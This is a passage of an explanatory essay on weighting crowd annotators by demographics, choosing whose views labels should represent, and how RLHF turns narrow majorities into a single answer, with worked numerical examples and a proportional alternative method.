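The same paper roughly tests how well one set of annotators can stand in for another with the same demographics. It split the 4,309 annotators of D3CODE, an international dataset on toxic comments, into two random halves and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects that were clear in one analysis were clear in both. Some disagreement is inevitable when effects are close to the threshold for counting as clear. But both halves are random samples of the same pool, so people who never chose to annotate could easily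 differ from them more than the halves differ from each other.

Language models have also learned little from demographic profiles. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict individual annotators' ratings on five tasks, using 147,297 annotations by 2,614 people. When the same people appeared in the training and test data, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions, but adding a unique ID for each annotator improved them far more. For annotators who were not in the training data, the profiles gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

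Orlikowski and colleagues traced this gain to annotators with a unique combination of characteristics. Each of their profiles identified a single person, so the model could learn that person's habits. There was no consistent gain for annotators who shared a profile. This is a reason to test any model of group opinion on annotators who were not in its training data.

A developer also can't safely ask a language model to supply a missing group's view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy from 23 open-weight models with those from groups of real annotators. When the prompt included no profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Telling a model to judge as a member of a particular group tended to move its ratings closer to majority groups' real ratings and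 further from minority groups' ratings, and the harm was largest for offensiveness.

### Small effects on people, larger effects on averages

Demographic weights may still be useful despite these results, because a characteristic that barely helps predict one person's label can matter for the average over thousands of people.

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* measured how much of the disagreement about the same text each demographic characteristic explains. No characteristic explained more than 6.2% in any of its three datasets. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

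Those numbers sound negligible, but they are on a squared scale. If two groups of equal size differ by d in how often they say yes, and the overall rate is near one half, group membership explains a share d² of the variance. The difference in agreement between same-group and mixed pairs is also d². Taking square roots gives the size of the gap, and multiplying by 0.25 gives the resulting error in a pool that is 75% one group and 25% the other:

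| Dataset | Most that one characteristic explains | Equivalent gap between two groups | Error in a 75/25 pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 6.2% | 25 points | 6.2 points |
| POPQUORN | 2.6% | 16 points | 4.0 points |
| DICES | 1.7% | 13 points | 3.3 points |

An error of 3 to 6 points on every post would be worth correcting, but these figures are upper limits, and real characteristics often have more than two categories. The gap may also change direction from post to post, as it did with politics in the study by Sap and colleagues. The weights would then still correct individual posts but hardly change the overall level.

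*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* shows the same contrast. When language models received only instructions, adding annotators' demographics raised accuracy on individuals only from 58.7% to 58.8%, but it reduced the mean squared error of the predicted population average from 0.191 to 0.128. The paper attributes this to averaging. One person's label contains much idiosyncratic variation that no profile can predict. Averaging shrinks this variation in proportion to the number of people included, but doesn't shrink real differences between groups.

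Part of the gain may arise only because the profiles make the model's answers vary. Each prediction was a yes or a no, and a model that sees only the text will tend to give the same answer for all of a post's annotators. Its predicted average is then close to 0% or 100%, which is badly wrong for any disputed post. A model that sees different profiles gives a mixture of answers, so its average falls somewhere in between even if the profiles don't help it predict how each annotator would answer. Shuffling the profiles between annotators would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect. The yes/no verdicts for the whole population, which are less affected by it, improved only from 67.3% to 69.0%.

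Developers can reasonably use demographic weights to correct the pool when a pilot shows a consistent gap between the groups, but the weights are a poor substitute for finding out what annotators believe about the subject of the task.

### False answers about who annotated

Some crowdworkers give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter warn that this will complicate any weighting scheme. More than 95% of POPQUORN's offensiveness annotators filled in the demographic questionnaire, but that figure doesn't measure how many answered truthfully.

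False answers about group membership distort the results for small groups most, because even a small fraction of a large group can be many people compared with a small group. In the earlier example, 30% of A people and 80% of B people would call a post offensive. Suppose the pool contains 90 A people and 10 B people, and 5% of the A people claim to be B. The recorded B group then has 14.5 members on average, of whom 4.5 are really from A, and its apparent rate falls from 80% to 64.5%. Weighting each recorded group to half the total gives 47.2% instead of the correct 55%. The unweighted figure is 35%, so the false answers cancel almost two-fifths of the 20-point correction.

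With 75 A people and 25 B people, the same 5% rate of false answers cancels about a quarter of the correction. In the pool of 90 A people and ten B people, B people falsely reporting that they are A has little effect, since 5% of ten adds only half a person to the group of 90.

If annotators could gain by claiming to belong to a scarce group, a developer can reduce false claims by asking about demographics before announcing which groups are needed, and by asking again later. Pei and Jurgens asked annotators to describe themselves after the task, even though the recruiting platform already held some of this information. Comparing the two records would expose careless or inconsistent answers, but not a person who tells the same lie twice. *Who and What?* removed accounts with conflicting characteristics, which may have belonged to more than one person.

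### Whom the labels should represent

Even if the annotators are honest and the correction uses the right characteristics, someone has to choose the target population. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter ask whether it should be the people who regularly use a model or the people it affects, and leave the question open. For political questions, citizens are a third option.

The choice can matter more than the correction itself. Suppose that B people are 20% of a forum's users, 50% of the country's adults and 70% of those whose accent the disputed post mocks. Weighting the same annotations to each population gives three different labels:

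| Target population | Share of B | "Offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the forum | 20% | 40% |
| Adults in the country | 50% | 55% |
| People with the accent | 70% | 65% |

The majority verdict changes between the first row and the second. No statistical test can say which row is correct.

Projects have chosen different target populations. Zhang and colleagues aimed to match each country's users of generative AI, while the sortition study aimed to match US adults. Citizens are easier to match because a census supplies their numbers. A company may know its users' ages and countries but seldom their education or ethnicity, and nobody keeps a register of the people a moderation system affects. Those people also differ from post to post, so a developer who wants to represent them needs different weights for different subjects. *Who and What?* similarly suggests recruiting many women from different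 backgrounds to annotate texts with slurs against women.

The three roles that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes for annotators help with this choice, because they determine whether the labels should represent a population at all. Each of its examples calls for different people:

| Question | Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extending the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would |
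| Is its advice on a medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant expertise |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample |
| Should it say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer? | Authority over the system | A random, representative sample |

Population weights make sense only in the last two rows. In the first row, a company that wants a certain tone has no reason to weight its annotators to match the census. In the second row, weighting would give most of the influence to people who don't know the dose.

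The election example is the most debatable, since the result is a fact. The paper treats the decision to refuse as a separate question about democratic legitimacy, on which the public should have a say. For offensiveness, it advises consulting the community's standards, but the developer still has to decide which community that is.

Sometimes a developer wants a diverse pool rather than a proportional one. When annotators are looking for ways an answer could hurt someone, people in the affected group may notice a harm that others miss. Suppose such a group is 1% of the population and the developer has deliberately recruited enough of its members to make up 20% of the pool. Post-stratification would give each of them a weight of 0.05. If all of them reported a harm and nobody else did, the weighted share of annotators reporting it would be only 1%, which would defeat the purpose of recruiting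 them. It would be better to treat their reports as a separate signal.

Weighting also can't give a pool democratic authority. It can make a group of volunteers more representative, but it doesn't bind the developer to their decisions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns of a kind of responsibility laundering, in which a company presents decisions as the public's while keeping control of them. A developer who writes the instructions, picks the population, sets the weights and can discard the result is still responsible for what the model does.

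Because one chatbot gets all these questions, the paper recommends separate annotation processes for different qualities instead of one pool for everything. This costs more, and someone must still decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. But it would let a developer apply population weights to judgments of offence without also applying them to medical facts.

### When a narrow majority becomes the only answer

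Suppose the groups, the population and the weights are all correct, and 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A classifier trained on soft labels can output this split, but a chatbot has to give an answer, and standard training can make it give the 51% answer every time.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show why. The scoring model gives the first answer a slightly higher score, and the chatbot learns to maximise its expected score. If the chatbot gives the first answer with probability π, this expected score is

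π × r₁ + (1 − π) × r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. As long as r₁ is larger, by however little, the expression is highest at π = 1. The size of the majority affects the scores but not the final behaviour.

Small errors in the weights can therefore have drastic effects. In the earlier example, 55% of the population but only 42.5% of the pool prefer a given answer. Unweighted training then produces a chatbot that never gives that answer, and weighted training produces one that always does, even though the population is almost evenly divided.

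In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes the result less extreme. With a penalty of strength λ, training multiplies the original odds of the two answers by exp((r₁ − r₂)/λ), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. A 51% majority corresponds to a score difference of log(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the trained model would give the majority's answer 51% of the time at λ = 1, 60% at λ = 0.1 and 98% at λ = 0.01. How often the trained model gives the minority's answer therefore depends on λ, which developers choose for other reasons.

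Kim and colleagues propose a method that aims directly for proportional answers. Ideally, a chatbot would give each answer as often as people rank it first. Comparisons of two answers at a time don't reveal what share of people rank an answer first, but they do set an upper limit on it. Everyone who ranks X first prefers it to every rival, so the share who rank X first can't be larger than the share who prefer X to its strongest rival. The method calculates this limit for every answer and sets the answers' probabilities in proportion to the limits.

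With two answers, the limits are 51% and 49%, and the chatbot's behaviour matches the population exactly. With more answers, the match is looser. In the following example, 45% of people rank the answers X, Z, Y, another 35% rank them Y, Z, X, and the remaining 20% rank them Z, X, Y:

| Answer | People who rank it first | Upper limit from comparisons | Proportional method | Standard training, no penalty |
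|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | 45% | 33% | 0% |
| Y | 35% | 35% | 26% | 0% |
| Z | 20% | 55% | 41% | 100% |

Standard training always gives Z, the compromise that few people like best. The proportional method gives all three answers, but it still gives Z twice its share because a popular second choice looks the same as a popular first choice in the comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based only on such comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/M of its proper share, where M is the number of answers, or one-fifth with ten answers.

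They also prove that a group that misreports its preferences can't raise its favourite answer's probability above the midpoint between its own share and 100%. A group with a 20% share could reach at most 60%, whereas under standard training a group can sometimes raise the probability to 100%.

Proportionality lowers average satisfaction. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the method's choices beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for standard RLHF. But every film received at least 49% of its proportional share on average, while under RLHF at least one film received nothing. The method has a setting that lets the developer move gradually from proportional answers toward the majority's choice.

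The results for language models are preliminary. With invented preferences about colours, the method gave every colour at least 9% of its share, compared with almost zero for direct preference optimisation. On a more realistic set of instructions, this minimum rose from 38% to 50% when the groups differed in preferred style, but only from 13% to 14% when they differed in expertise. GPT-4.1 both supplied the preferences and sorted the answers on the realistic set, so that test doesn't show how the method works with human annotators.

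The method needs no record of who belongs to which group, but the group proportions it recovers are those of the people who supplied the comparisons. If that pool is unrepresentative, the chatbot's answers will be skewed in the same way, so a developer would still have to apply population weights to the comparisons before calculating the limits.

It is also not always desirable for a chatbot to give each answer in proportion to how many people favor it. For a question of taste, such as which film to watch, varying the answer fairly reflects minority preferences. But if 10% of annotators are wrong about a medication dose, the chatbot should not give patients the wrong dose 10% of the time. And if 55% of the population would remove a post, a moderator who removed 55% of identical posts at random would match that split but treat the people who wrote them arbitrarily.
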